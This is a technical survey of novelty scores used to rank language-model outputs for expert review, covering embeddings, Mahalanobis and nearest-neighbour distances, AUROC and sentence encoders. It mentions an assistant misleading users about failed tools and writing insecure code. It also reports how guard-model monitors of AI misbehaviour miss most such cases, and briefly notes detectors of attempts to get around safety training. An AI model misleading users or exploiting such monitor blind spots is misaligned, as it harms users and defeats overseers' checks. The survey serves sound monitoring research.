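# The choice of representation in novelty scores for language-model outputs

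## What a novelty score measures and the choices behind it

A novelty score measures how far one output of a language model lies from a set of outputs that people already know, called the reference set. A higher score means a less familiar output. Researchers have long studied closely related problems under the names anomaly detection, outlier detection and, more recently, out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, where OOD means drawn from a different source than the reference data. According to *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020), the methods are essentially the same under all these names.

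A novelty score is useful because models write faster than experts can check, so somebody has to decide what the experts read first. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested ways to make that decision on 720 answers, half of them wrong, and assumed that reviewers could check only 144. Even a perfect ranking would leave 216 of the 360 wrong answers (60%) unread, and a random order would leave 80%. They compared a ranking by estimated risk of error with one that also weighed how serious each error was and how easily a reviewer could fix it. Both came within a percentage point of the 60% minimum, but the risk ranking selected about 43 errors that the benchmark's rules could repair, while the other selected about 102.

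A novelty score is used to direct experts' attention to whatever they have not seen yet. This assumes that they may learn much more from the first instance of an unknown mistake than from the fortieth instance of a known one.

Suppose a hospital is testing a model on questions about medicines. The patient has an underactive thyroid, and the right answer is 100 micrograms of levothyroxine a day. Experts have already caught the model answering "Give 100 milligrams of levothyroxine once a day, before breakfast", a thousandfold overdose. Two more outputs come in:

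- Output A: "The usual levothyroxine dose is 100 mg, taken each morning on an empty stomach."
- Output B: "Give 100 milligrams of losartan once a day, before breakfast."

Output A makes the known mistake in new words. Output B is a near-copy, a text that keeps almost all the wording of another but changes a fact. It names losartan, a blood-pressure drug for which 100 milligrams is an ordinary daily dose, so the unit is right but the drug is wrong. A reviewer wants to see B first because its mistake is new.

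A crude novelty score is the share of the familiar answer's ten words that are missing from the new output. B keeps nine of the ten and scores 0.1, while A keeps only "levothyroxine" and "100" and scores 0.8, so A ranks first. Another score looks up the type of mistake and gives 0 for a known type and 1 for an unknown one. A then gets 0 and B gets 1, so B ranks first. Both scores are calculated correctly, but the first measures novelty of wording and the second measures novelty of error. Which output is more novel is undefined until someone chooses which kind of novelty to measure.

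Ahmed and Courville (2019) made the same point about images in *Detecting semantic anomalies*, where they wrote that OOD detection is "too broad to be meaningful" without a stated context. Their example is a photograph of a kitchen with a bed in the middle. The picture is an anomaly for a system that classifies rooms, but a system that recognises objects should identify the bed as usual, regardless of the room.

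### The four choices

In practice nobody has a table of error types that covers mistakes not yet seen, so novelty scores compare vectors instead. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, give a compact formula for the novelty of an output y:

novelty(y) = the minimum, over all texts d in C, of 1 − cos(φ(y), φ(d))

Here φ uses a neural network to turn a text into an embedding, which is a vector of numbers. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, so the score is low if the embedding of even one text in C points in nearly the same direction as that of y. The formula requires choosing a reference set C, a network and layer to supply the vectors, a pooling method to merge many vectors into one, and a distance, which here is one minus the cosine to the closest text. The second and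 third choices together define φ.

**The reference set.** Davydov and colleagues wanted to know how far models go beyond their training data, so their C is the entire pretraining corpus of SmolLM, a family of small open models. The embeddings and indices take up about 20 terabytes. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) uses a much smaller reference set. It compares the reasoning in an answer with the reasoning in the model's other answers from the same group, then rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1 within the group. The most unusual answer in a group therefore scores 1, even if all the answers are nearly alike. For expert review, the natural reference set is the outputs that experts have checked. Output B would probably look routine against a pretraining corpus, because recommendations of 100 milligrams of losartan a day are common in medical text, but the drug is new among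 the checked answers about this patient. Once an expert has read B, it joins the reference set, so the next answer with that drug should score lower.

**The network and the layer.** Nearly all current language models and text encoders are transformers. A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a learned starting vector for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention adds to every token's vector a weighted mix of information from other tokens, and a small network then transforms each vector separately. Attention usually uses only earlier tokens in models that generate text, but many encoders use tokens on both sides. A token's vector after a given layer is its hidden state, or activation, at that layer. For example, the token "milligrams" starts with the same vector in every text, but after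 a few layers its hidden state also carries information about the number before it. An answer of 20 tokens in a 12-layer network yields 240 hidden states, each with hundreds or thousands of numbers, and the designer of a novelty score has to choose which of them to use.

The choice of network limits what a novelty score can detect, because no distance formula can recover a difference that the vectors lack. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its training had never required it to distinguish dogs from cats, so the dogs' vectors landed among the cats', and a distance score detected the dogs barely better than chance. Similarly, if a text network represents both levothyroxine and losartan as "a pill once a day", Output B's vector will be very close to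 the familiar answer's. The networks available for scoring text differ in what their training led them to distinguish. A sentence encoder learns to give texts of similar meaning similar embeddings. A fine-tuned classifier learns a fixed list of categories. A reward model learns from human preferences to grade outputs, and the policy model, which wrote the output, learns to produce text.

A transformer produces one vector per token, but the distance needs one per text, so the token vectors have to be pooled. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, average the final-layer hidden states of all the output tokens. For example, tokens at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 2) average to (1, 1). They compute a separate embedding for the input in the same way. Keeping the two separate is useful because an unusual question can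 get a routine answer, and vice versa. Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, use the hidden state of the beginning-of-text token from the second-to-last layer of the RoBERTa encoder, relying on attention to have gathered information from the rest of the text into it. Both methods lose information. In a plain average over a hundred tokens, a wrong drug name that takes up one token has only a hundredth of the weight.

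Besides cosine distance, common options are the distance to the k-th nearest member of the reference set, the Mahalanobis distance, which scales each direction by how much the reference set varies along it, and the relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts the distance to a broader background set. Scaling can change which output ranks as more novel. Suppose one axis represents wording and the other content, with the familiar answer at (0, 0), Output A at (3, 0.5) and Output B at (0.5, 2). In straight-line distance, A is 3.0 from the familiar answer and B is 2.1, so A ranks as more novel. Stretching the content axis by a factor of three changes these distances to 3.4 for A and 6.0 for B, so B now ranks as more novel, although the outputs and the information in their vectors are the same.

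Some scores treat a point as unusual when the data are thin around it. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, proved that such scores depend on how the data are represented. In one dimension, if an invertible function f re-describes every point x, the density at the new point is the old density p(x) divided by |f′(x)|, the amount by which f stretches the line there. Suppose the density is 0.8 at one point and 0.4 at another, so the second looks more unusual. If f stretches the line fourfold around the first point and leaves the second alone, the density at the first falls to 0.2, and it now looks more unusual than the second. Le Lan and Dinh show that a suitable f can produce any ranking, or make all points equally dense so that no outliers remain. This holds even when the true distribution is known exactly. More data will not settle which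 differences should count, and they advise building that knowledge into the method explicitly. Most embeddings make the problem worse because they also discard information, which the invertible functions in the theorem do not.

An unfamiliar output may still be correct. Davydov and colleagues scored two correct answers to the question of what happens if you swallow gum. One was almost five times as similar to the pretraining text as a typical human-written answer, and the other was about half as similar. They also point out that nonsense gets a high novelty score because it does not appear in the training data.

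### AUROC

Researchers mostly compare scores using the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For every possible threshold, the curve shows the share of new items that a score flags against the share of familiar items that it flags by mistake. The area is the probability that a randomly chosen new item scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one, as Hanley and McNeil (1982) explained to radiologists in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*. A value of 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

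One can compute the AUROC by comparing every new output with every familiar one. Suppose three new outputs score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and two familiar ones score 0.5 and 0.3. Each of the six pairs counts as 1 point if the new output scores higher, half a point if the scores tie and 0 otherwise. The new outputs at 0.9 and 0.6 score higher than both familiar ones, which gives 4 points. The one at 0.3 ties with one familiar output and scores lower than the other, which adds half a point. The total is 4.5 out of 6, an AUROC of 0.75. Hanley and McNeil did the same with a radiologist's ratings of 58 normal and 51 abnormal brain scans. The total was about 2,642 points from 2,958 pairs, an AUROC of 0.893.

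AUROC uses only the order of the scores, which suits a reading queue, but it weighs the whole queue equally, which suits it less well. If 10 of 1,000 outputs are new and the AUROC is 0.95, the average new output has about 50 familiar ones ahead of it, and a reviewer who stops after 20 might see none of the 10. Ahmed and Courville chose not to report AUROC because it is too optimistic when the interesting items are rare. They used average precision instead, which depends on how many of the flagged items are new.

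### Semantic and background shift, near and far OOD

The standard terms for the difference between Outputs A and B are semantic shift and background shift. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, assume that a text has two kinds of features. Semantic features vary with the label that matters for the task, while background features, such as genre or formality, have the same distribution whatever the label is. Semantic shift is a change in the semantic features, as when a flight-booking system gets a request for meal vouchers. Background shift is a change in the background features, as when a film-review classifier is given book reviews, where praise is worded much the same but "book" replaces "movie". Researchers working on images often use "covariate shift" for a change that leaves the label alone.

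If outputs are labeled by the kind of mistake, Output A is a background shift and Output B is a semantic shift. For an editor who checks only tone and style, A would be the semantic shift and B the background shift.

Arora and colleagues then tried two scores on both kinds of shift. The first was the perplexity of a language model, GPT-2, which measures how poorly the model predicts a text after training on the familiar ones. The second was the lack of confidence of a RoBERTa classifier. Neither is a distance between embeddings, but the pattern carries a warning for distances. The figures are AUROCs:

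| Familiar texts | New texts | Main shift | Perplexity | Classifier confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | Long film reviews | Background | 0.979 | 0.662 |
| News on five topics | News on other topics | Semantic | 0.602 | 0.789 |
| Film reviews | The same kind of reviews, minimally edited to reverse the verdict | Semantic | 0.535 | 0.637 |

Perplexity depends on everything in a text, so a change of style raises it. The classifier's score depends mostly on the features that separate its labels. The bottom row is the closest to Output B because people edited each review as little as they could to reverse its meaning. Both scores did poorly on that row.

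Uppaal and colleagues found a similar gap with real embedding distances. On embeddings from pretrained RoBERTa without fine-tuning, the Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 0.996 when the texts shifted from one collection of film reviews to another, but only 0.550 when the new texts were news stories from the same source on unseen topics. Nearest-neighbour distance on the same embeddings gave 0.967 and 0.816, respectively. A high AUROC for "OOD detection" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which shift was tested.

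Arora and colleagues concede that both shifts often occur together in real texts, and they sort their cases by whichever is more prominent. In dosing advice, a single word can involve both shifts. Changing "micrograms" to "milligrams" replaces three letters and multiplies the dose by a thousand.

Near OOD and far OOD describe how much data differs from the familiar data, but the terms are used loosely. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021) bases the distinction on similarity of meaning. For a network trained on one set of everyday object photographs, a similar set with different classes is near, and photographs of house numbers are far. The best AUROC before that paper was about 0.85 on the near task and close to 0.99 on the far one. The benchmark *OpenOOD* (2022) bases the distinction on the type of shift. Its near sets differ from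 the familiar data only in meaning, while its far sets also have an obvious change of style or domain. For text, Ren and colleagues use source and genre. Their model was trained to summarise BBC articles, so they counted news from other publishers as near, and forum posts and chat transcripts as far.

Under the *OpenOOD* definition, Output B is about as near as an output can get, because only one word changed and the style stayed the same. The review of anomaly detection warns that an item like this, with an abnormal meaning, can lie very close to normal ones in the raw features. Ren and colleagues' best distance score for outputs reached 0.958 and 0.962 on their two near sets, but those sets differed in publisher and house style as well as in the stories. These results are therefore weak evidence that the score would detect a sentence in which only levothyroxine had been replaced with losartan.

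## Mahalanobis, relative Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distances

Once the reference set and the embeddings are fixed, the distance formula sets how much each difference between outputs counts.

### The formulas

Let z be the embedding of a new output and r the embedding of a familiar one, each with D coordinates. Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance:

‖z − r‖ = √((z₁ − r₁)² + … + (z_D − r_D)²)

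Cosine distance compares only the directions of the two vectors:

1 − cos(z, r) = 1 − (z · r) / (‖z‖ ‖r‖)

Here z · r is the sum of the products of matching coordinates, and ‖z‖ is the length of z. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) point the same way, so their cosine distance is 0, but their Euclidean distance is 5. Normalising the vectors, which means dividing each by its own length, makes the squared Euclidean distance twice the cosine distance, so both formulas then give the same ranking.

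Neither formula takes account of how much the reference set varies. The Mahalanobis distance (MD) does. In its simplest form it treats the whole reference set as one Gaussian, a single bell-shaped cloud of points:

1. Average the reference embeddings to get their mean, μ.
2. Compute the covariance matrix S, which is the average of (r − μ)(r − μ)ᵀ over all reference embeddings r. Its diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate, and its other entries record how pairs of coordinates vary together.
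3. Score the new output by MD(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − μ).

This is strictly a squared distance. Some papers take the square root, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

If the reference outputs carry labels, such as types of error, one can fit a Gaussian to each class. Each class k has its own mean μₖ, but all classes share one covariance matrix, computed from each output's deviation from the mean of its own class. The score is the distance to the nearest class, minₖ MDₖ(z). For example, *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) uses two classes, safe and unsafe, with features from a model that screens requests to a chatbot. It treats a request as unfamiliar if the request's features lie far from both classes.

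Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, proposed the relative Mahalanobis distance (RMD). It subtracts the distance to a second Gaussian, fitted to background data:

RMDₖ(z) = MDₖ(z) − MD₀(z)

The score is again the minimum over the classes, and both terms have to be squared distances. The logarithm of a Gaussian's density is −½ MD plus a constant, so RMD compares how well the nearest class's Gaussian and the background Gaussian fit an output. In the 2021 paper, the background is the same reference set with the labels ignored. If the reference set has no labels, the two Gaussians are identical and every output gets an RMD of 0, so the background has to come from a separate, broader collection.

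The nearest-neighbour distance needs no Gaussian:

1. Normalise the embeddings of the new output and of every reference output.
2. Compute the distance from the new output to each reference output.
3. Sort these distances and take the k-th smallest as the score.

With k = 1, this gives the same ranking as the cosine formula of Davydov and colleagues. In a review queue, checking one instance of an error is then enough to lower the scores of its close repeats. With k = 10, reviewers would have to check ten instances first, but a single odd text in the reference set would distort the scores less.

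### How irrelevant directions drown a real difference

MD is easier to understand as a sum. The covariance matrix has D eigenvectors v₁ to v_D, which are perpendicular directions along which the reference set varies without correlation. The eigenvalue λ of each direction is the variance of the reference set along it. In these terms,

S = λ₁v₁v₁ᵀ + … + λ_D v_D v_Dᵀ

Inverting S keeps the directions and replaces each λ with 1/λ. Let l₁ = v₁ᵀ(z − μ) be the new output's coordinate along the first eigenvector, measured from the mean, and likewise for the others. Substituting these into the formula for MD gives

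MD(z) = l₁²/λ₁ + l₂²/λ₂ + … + l_D²/λ_D

Each term in the squared Mahalanobis distance is the squared number of standard deviations by which the output differs from the mean in one direction. For a familiar output, each term averages about 1, whether or not its direction is related to errors.

Suppose a new kind of error moves an output by five standard deviations in one direction, which adds 25 to its MD. Suppose also that 100 other directions are unrelated to the error. Each of these adds a squared standard normal variable, which has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2, to the MD of new and familiar outputs alike. The sum over the 100 directions has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of √200, or about 14. A typical new output therefore scores about 125 and a typical familiar one about 101.

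The gap is less than two standard deviations. Among 1,000 familiar outputs, about 50 would score above 125 and rank ahead of the new one. The AUROC is about 0.88. It would drop to about 0.65 with 1,000 irrelevant directions and rise to almost exactly 1 if one measured only the useful direction.

RMD can remove this noise. If the background has the same mean and variance as the reference set in the 100 irrelevant directions, those directions contribute equally to MD and MD₀, so they cancel. Suppose that in the useful direction the background has the same mean but five times the standard deviation. The new output then adds 25 to MD and only 1 to MD₀, so its RMD is 24, while a typical familiar output has an RMD of about 1. This works only if the background varies more than the reference set in the directions reviewers care about. If it varies as little as the reference set in the useful direction,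 the new output's RMD is 25 − 25 = 0, and RMD cancels the signal along with the noise.

Ren and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a simulation with 1,024 coordinates. Two familiar classes had means of −1 and 1 on the first coordinate, the new data had means of −3 and 3, and the standard deviation was 0.25 on every coordinate. New points lay about eight standard deviations from the nearest class, which added about 64 to MD, but the other 1,023 coordinates added noise with a standard deviation of about 45. MD reached an AUROC of 83.13% and RMD reached 100%.

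They also tested real text from CLINC, a collection of requests to a virtual assistant sorted by what the user wants. The task was to detect requests that fit none of the known categories. With embeddings from the pretrained text encoder BERT, MD reached 75.48% and RMD 91.98%. After fine-tuning BERT to classify the known requests, MD reached 97.92% and RMD 97.62%. They conjecture that fine-tuning had removed most of the uninformative directions, so RMD had little left to cancel. Fine-tuning did not close the gap on bacterial DNA sequences, where MD still reached only 55.87%, against 72.04% for RMD.

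These results are five years old and concern short requests rather than model outputs, so they are better evidence for the mechanism than for how well RMD would work in a review queue. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2025) found the same pattern in newer image models. RMD improved on MD in most settings and helped most when the network had not been fine-tuned on the familiar images.

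Dropping the directions with the least variance can help, but those directions are sometimes the most useful. In one of the image experiments by Ren and colleagues, new and familiar images differed mainly in the 120 directions with the most variance. The best cutoff raised the AUROC from about 75% to 79.72%, slightly less than RMD's 81.08%, but finding it required examples of the new images. By contrast, Janiak and colleagues found an image model that did best when they used mainly its low-variance directions. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise places the most informative anomalies in dimensions that hardly vary during normal use.

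### Why a uniform reference set magnifies style

Dividing by the variance can also rank the wrong output first. Suppose an embedding has two axes, style and content, and the reference set is centred at (0, 0). The familiar outputs come from one model answering in one format, so their standard deviation in style is only 0.5, but they cover many subjects, so their standard deviation in content is 2. A reworded old error sits at (2, 0) and a new error in familiar wording sits at (0, 3). The background has a standard deviation of 2 on both axes.

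| Score | Reworded old error (2, 0) | New error (0, 3) | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared Euclidean distance | 4 | 9 | New error |
| MD | 4 / 0.25 = 16 | 9 / 4 = 2.25 | Reworded old error |
| RMD | 16 − 1 = 15 | 2.25 − 2.25 = 0 | Reworded old error |

Euclidean distance gives the order a reviewer wants. MD reverses it because a shift of 2 in style is four standard deviations, while a shift of 3 in content is only one and a half. RMD widens the gap between the two scores from 13.75 to 15 because it cancels whatever varies equally in the reference set and the background, here the content.

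The more uniform the style of the reference set, the more any change of style raises the MD. This is a problem for reviewing, since checked outputs often come from one model with one prompt and one house format. One remedy is to add paraphrases of the familiar outputs to the reference set. If they raise the standard deviation in style to 2, the MD of the reworded error drops to 1 and the new error ranks first. RMD would then need a different background, because with the old one both outputs would score 0. A background with a standard deviation of 4 in content would give the new error an RMD of about 1.7 and leave the reworded one at 0.

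Nearest-neighbour distance has the same problem. Among 100 reference outputs drawn at random from the original Gaussian, three or four will typically lie within 0.5 of the new error, and almost certainly none will lie within 0.5 of the reworded one. The reworded error again looks more novel, this time because it lies in an empty region.

The effect can be large in a language model. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained a guard model, which classifies conversations as safe or unsafe, and fitted one Gaussian to its final-layer activations on safe conversations. They added the resulting MD to the guard model's own score and set the threshold so that the combined score flagged 1% of ordinary safe conversations. When they translated safe conversations into Swahili, the combined score flagged 98.4%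 of the translations, while the guard model alone flagged none.

Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the reference set cut this to 7.6%. The average share of misbehaviour that the score caught stayed at 44.8%.

An example shows how 20 texts can matter so much. Suppose 10,000 reference texts have a variance of 0.01 in some direction, and a new text lies 10 units from their mean in that direction. This adds 100/0.01 = 10,000 to the new text's MD. Adding 20 texts at the same distance to the reference set raises the variance to about 0.21, which reduces the contribution to below 500.

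Translation is an extreme change of wording that would rarely appear in a review queue by accident. But the same combined score caught only 1.8% of conversations in which the assistant wrote insecure code and 2.7% of those in which it misled the user about missing or failed tools. Feng and colleagues suggest that the guard model's activations had merged cases that its training data did not require it to distinguish.

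### Clusters and tight groups

MD with one Gaussian assumes that familiar outputs form a single cluster. Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo (2022) argue in *RAINPROOF* that this assumption is wrong for systems that generate text. They plotted the encoder features of sentences given to translation models and found several clusters. With a classifier, one can fit a Gaussian to each class, but translation and dialogue have no obvious equivalent of classes.

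The mean of several clusters may lie where there are no familiar outputs. Suppose half of the familiar outputs are full answers, clustered around −4 on some axis, and half are refusals, clustered around 4, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. The overall mean is 0 and the overall variance is 16.25. A strange mixture of answer and refusal at 0 gets an MD of 0, the lowest possible score, and so comes last in the queue, while an ordinary refusal at 4 gets 16/16.25, or about 1.

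A nearest-neighbour distance avoids this because it depends only on nearby points. The mixture is several units from any familiar output, while an ordinary refusal has many close neighbours. Fitting one Gaussian per cluster also works but requires finding the clusters first. The mixture then lies eight standard deviations from either mean and gets an MD of 64.

The scores in *RAINPROOF* support the objection less clearly than the plots do. MD reached an AUROC of 0.92 when the input was in the wrong language, 0.78 when it came from another domain and 0.84 on unfamiliar dialogue. Darrin and colleagues proposed an alternative based on the model's output probabilities, and its best versions reached 0.95, 0.86 and 0.86. They also compared MD with a maximum-cosine score, which resembles a distance to the nearest neighbour. On a large Russian–German translation model, the cosine score reached 0.70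 and MD 0.62, but on closely related languages MD reached 0.70 and the cosine score 0.61. All of these distances used features of the inputs, so the results do not show whether the outputs also form clusters.

A different problem arises when the new outputs are very similar to one another. The average MD of a group is the squared distance of its centre from the reference mean plus the spread of the group around that centre. Suppose there are nine uncorrelated features, each scaled to have a variance of 1 among the familiar outputs. Familiar outputs then have an average MD of 0 + 9 = 9. If a new group has a centre at a squared distance of 1 and a spread of 6, its average MD is 7, so its members score as more familiar on average even though their centre is farther from the reference mean.

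Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, tested nine features that summarise how the internal vectors of a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, change from layer to layer as it reads a text. The reference set was 200 to 250 normal texts. On hateful and ordinary tweets of similar length, a linear classifier trained on labelled examples scored an AUROC of 0.644, so the features did contain information about the difference. The Mahalanobis distance on the same features scored 0.444, which means it tended to rank hateful tweets as more familiar than ordinary ones. On ironic tweets, the classifier scored 0.614 and the Mahalanobis distance 0.435, and the distance to the tenth-nearest neighbour was also below chance.

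Saghir then used the labels to rescale the new group's spread without moving its centre. This raised the AUROC for hateful tweets from 0.444 to 0.545 but lowered it for spam messages from 0.742 to 0.636, so the rescaling does not help in every case. These experiments used texts given to a model rather than generated by it. Still, a new error that a model repeats in almost the same words would form such a tight group, and its members could be ranked near the bottom of the queue.

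The choice of embedding can matter more than the choice between simple and elaborate detectors. *Text-ADBench* (Xiao and Fan, 2025) paired 33 embeddings, most of them from large language models, with ten detectors, including the distance to the third-nearest neighbour but not MD. Neural-network detectors had no advantage over simple ones such as the neighbour distance. On text-message spam, the average AUROC across detectors ranged from 40% with an early word-vector model to 91% with an embedding from LLaMA-2. Two other tests treated positive film reviews as familiar and negative ones as new. No embedding averaged above 57% on IMDB reviews, while the best averaged 72% on single sentences from reviews.

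### Estimating the covariance from few outputs

MD needs a covariance matrix, and a reviewed set is usually too small to estimate one. Llama-3-8B has hidden states of 4,096 numbers, so the matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries. If experts have checked 500 outputs, the deviations of those outputs' hidden states from their mean span at most 499 directions. At least 3,597 eigenvalues are therefore zero, and the matrix has no inverse. Even with somewhat more outputs than dimensions, the smallest eigenvalues tend to be underestimated, and MD gives those directions the most weight.

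This situation is normal in work on language models. *LPDS* (2026), which studies how models perform on harder variations of the same problem, averages the hidden states of each response at one layer and measures MD to a Gaussian fitted to the model's correct responses, using up to 200 per problem. Without some correction, a covariance matrix estimated from 200 vectors has at most 199 non-zero eigenvalues.

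There are several common corrections:

- **Adding a constant.** Saghir adds 0.001 to every variance before inverting the matrix. A direction in which the reference set never varied then gets a weight of 1,000, so a deviation of only 0.1 adds 10 to MD.
- **Shrinkage.** One mixes the estimated matrix with a simpler one, often a matrix with the same variance in every direction. The Ledoit–Wolf method calculates the proportions from the data.
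- **Keeping only the diagonal.** *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints* scales each of 4,096 dimensions by its own standard deviation and ignores correlations within a layer. It then uses Ledoit–Wolf to combine the scores of the layers, which are few enough for a full matrix.
- **Reducing the dimensions.** *TrajGuard* (2026), which detects attempts to get around a model's safety training, first projects hidden states onto their main directions of variation and then applies shrinkage as well. The projection discards directions in which the data hardly vary, including any in which a new error would have stood out.

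Such corrections can change the ranking. If a constant c is added to both variances in the earlier example (0.25 in style and 4 in content), the reworded error scores 4/(0.25 + c) and the new error scores 9/(4 + c). The reworded error ranks first when c is below 2.75, the two tie at 2.75, and the new error ranks first above that. As c grows, MD approaches a rescaled Euclidean distance, so a larger c gives the reference set's variances less influence on the ranking.

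A nearest-neighbour distance requires no covariance matrix, so it is easier to use with a small reference set. It still weights every coordinate of the normalised vectors equally, so irrelevant coordinates can obscure a difference here too.

### Removing the length of the vectors

Nearest-neighbour scores usually use normalised vectors, but standard MD does not. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) showed that this matters for image models. If the features in each class were Gaussian with a shared covariance, their lengths would vary little within a class. In many models the lengths varied widely, and images with short feature vectors got low distances whether they were familiar or not. Simple synthetic images, some of them a single colour, tend to produce short vectors, and one model, SwinV2, failed 10 of 17 tests that used them.

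The proposed remedy is to normalise every vector before computing the means and the covariance, and to normalise each new vector too. SwinV2 then failed none of the 17 tests. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the average share of new images accepted as familiar across 44 models fell from 42.5% to 34.9% for the Mahalanobis distance and from 41.8% to 38.9% for RMD. It was 48.9% for the nearest-neighbour distance. Normalising made little difference or slightly worsened results in a few models whose vector lengths already varied about as much as expected under a Gaussian.

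Normalising also discards information, since the length of a vector may differ between new and familiar items. Janiak and colleagues therefore divide each vector by its length raised to a power β. Setting β to 0 leaves the vector unchanged, 1 normalises it fully, and values in between remove part of the variation in length. They choose β from the familiar data alone, using a measure of how those data are spread, which often worked better than fixing it at 0 or 1. Both papers tested only image models. A designer using language-model embeddings would need to compare the rankings with and without normalisation on outputs that experts have already sorted.

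## General-purpose sentence encoders

General-purpose sentence encoders are the easiest source of embeddings. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026) describes a current one from Google that handles text, images and sound. The part that reads text is a transformer with 24 layers and 271 million parameters. Its developers started from a Gemma 4 language model and changed the attention so that each token can attend to the tokens before and after it. The encoder averages the last layer's hidden states, converts the average into a vector of 768 numbers and normalises it.

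### Training on pairs

Developers train an encoder on pairs of texts that should match, such as a question and a passage that answers it. Each question also comes with negatives, which are texts that should not match it. Training then reduces a contrastive loss, which is low when the question lies closer to its match than to the negatives. The usual version is called InfoNCE, and *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (2026) gives it in this form:

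L = −log [ exp(sim(q, p⁺)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(q, p)/τ) ]

Here q is the embedding of the question, p⁺ is the embedding of its match, and sim is usually the cosine. The sum runs over the match and all the negatives. The temperature τ is a small positive number, which *Giga-Embeddings* (2026) sets to 0.02.

Suppose the match has a cosine of 0.80 with the question and two negatives have cosines of 0.70 and 0.30. Relative to the match, the negatives add exp(−0.10/0.02) ≈ 0.007 and exp(−0.50/0.02) ≈ 0. The fraction is 1/1.007 and the loss is about 0.007. If the first negative had a cosine of 0.79 instead, it would add exp(−0.01/0.02) ≈ 0.61 and the loss would be about 0.47. At this temperature, training acts almost entirely on negatives that are about as close to the question as the match is.

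Most negatives come from pairs already in the training data. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) explains that training processes pairs in batches, and that each question can use the matches of all the other questions in its batch as negatives. A batch of 1,000 pairs gives each question 999 negatives. Most of these are about unrelated subjects, so the encoder soon stops learning from them. Developers therefore add hard negatives, which resemble the match but do not answer the question.

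### The pairs decide what counts as close

Suppose a training question asks how much levothyroxine a patient should take, and the matching passage recommends 100 micrograms a day. The other passages in the batch are about tax law, football and cooking. An embedding that encodes only "levothyroxine dosage" is enough to bring the loss close to zero, and the loss would be just as low if the matching passage said "milligrams" instead.

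Training on different pairs would produce a different embedding space. If developers paired the correct answer with a paraphrase and used the milligram version as a hard negative, the encoder would have to encode the unit. If they paired texts by the same author, it would learn to encode style.

Hard negatives could in principle teach an encoder to separate right answers from wrong ones, but common filters tend to remove the most useful ones. Developers use these filters because a passage very similar to the match may also be a correct answer that nobody labelled. *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026), which covers encoders for page images, keeps a hard negative only if its similarity to the question is below 95% of the match's. If the match scores 0.80, the limit is 0.76, so a near-copy scoring 0.79 would be dropped. GISTEmbed, as described in *Mecellem Models* (2026), similarly uses a second encoder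 as a guide and ignores any negative that the guide does not place clearly farther from the question than the match. If the guide does not separate micrograms from milligrams, the new encoder cannot learn the difference from that example.

The main benchmarks give developers little reason to change this. The English version of MTEB, the most widely used one, has 41 datasets. According to *Steering beyond Language* (2026), they cover retrieval, reranking, clustering, classification of single texts and of pairs, textual similarity and summarisation. None of these tasks tests whether a statement is true. Jina AI's *jina-embeddings-v5-text-small* (2026), a strong encoder for its size, averages 71.7 on this benchmark, but that score is little evidence of whether it would separate two doses. Even on these tasks, scores depend partly on wording. Frank and Afli (2026) found in *The Harder Text Embedding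 Benchmark (HTEB)* that English scores fell by an average of 8.4 points when a language model reworded, lengthened, shortened or translated the texts, and by 4.6 points when translations were excluded.

### Right and wrong answers on the same subject

Marín (2026) argues in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs* that contrastive training groups answers by vocabulary, topic and sentence form, whether or not they are true. "Sydney" and "Canberra" are both natural replies to a question about Australia's capital, so the encoder should place them close together.

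To test this on realistic mistakes, Marín had a person without expert knowledge answer 212 questions from memory, and kept the answers about as long as the correct ones. The average cosine between a wrong answer and the right one ranged from 0.72 to 0.92 across four encoders. On HaluEval, a benchmark for which ChatGPT wrote false answers on request, the same encoders gave averages from 0.10 to 0.78. Every encoder placed the human mistakes much closer to the correct answers than the HaluEval ones.

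The kind of mistake mattered too. Marín counted how often the right answer lay closer to the question than the wrong one did, where guessing would give 50%. The rate was 88% for questions about how something works. One wrong answer to such a question described the gene-editing tool CRISPR as a way to correct protein folding, which brought in vocabulary from another part of biology. The rate was only 57% for questions whose answers follow a fixed template, such as what a database command does. Dosing advice looks more like the second kind, since the drug or the number can change without changing the form of the sentence.

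On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, the cosine between question and answer gave an AUROC of 0.365 for picking out the true answers, because the false answers tended to lie closer to the question. A classifier trained on the embeddings reached 0.731, but Marín attributes this to style, because the true answers in that set are longer and more hedged. The 212 mistakes all came from one English speaker, and the encoders were small models several years old, so the exact figures may not hold for current encoders.

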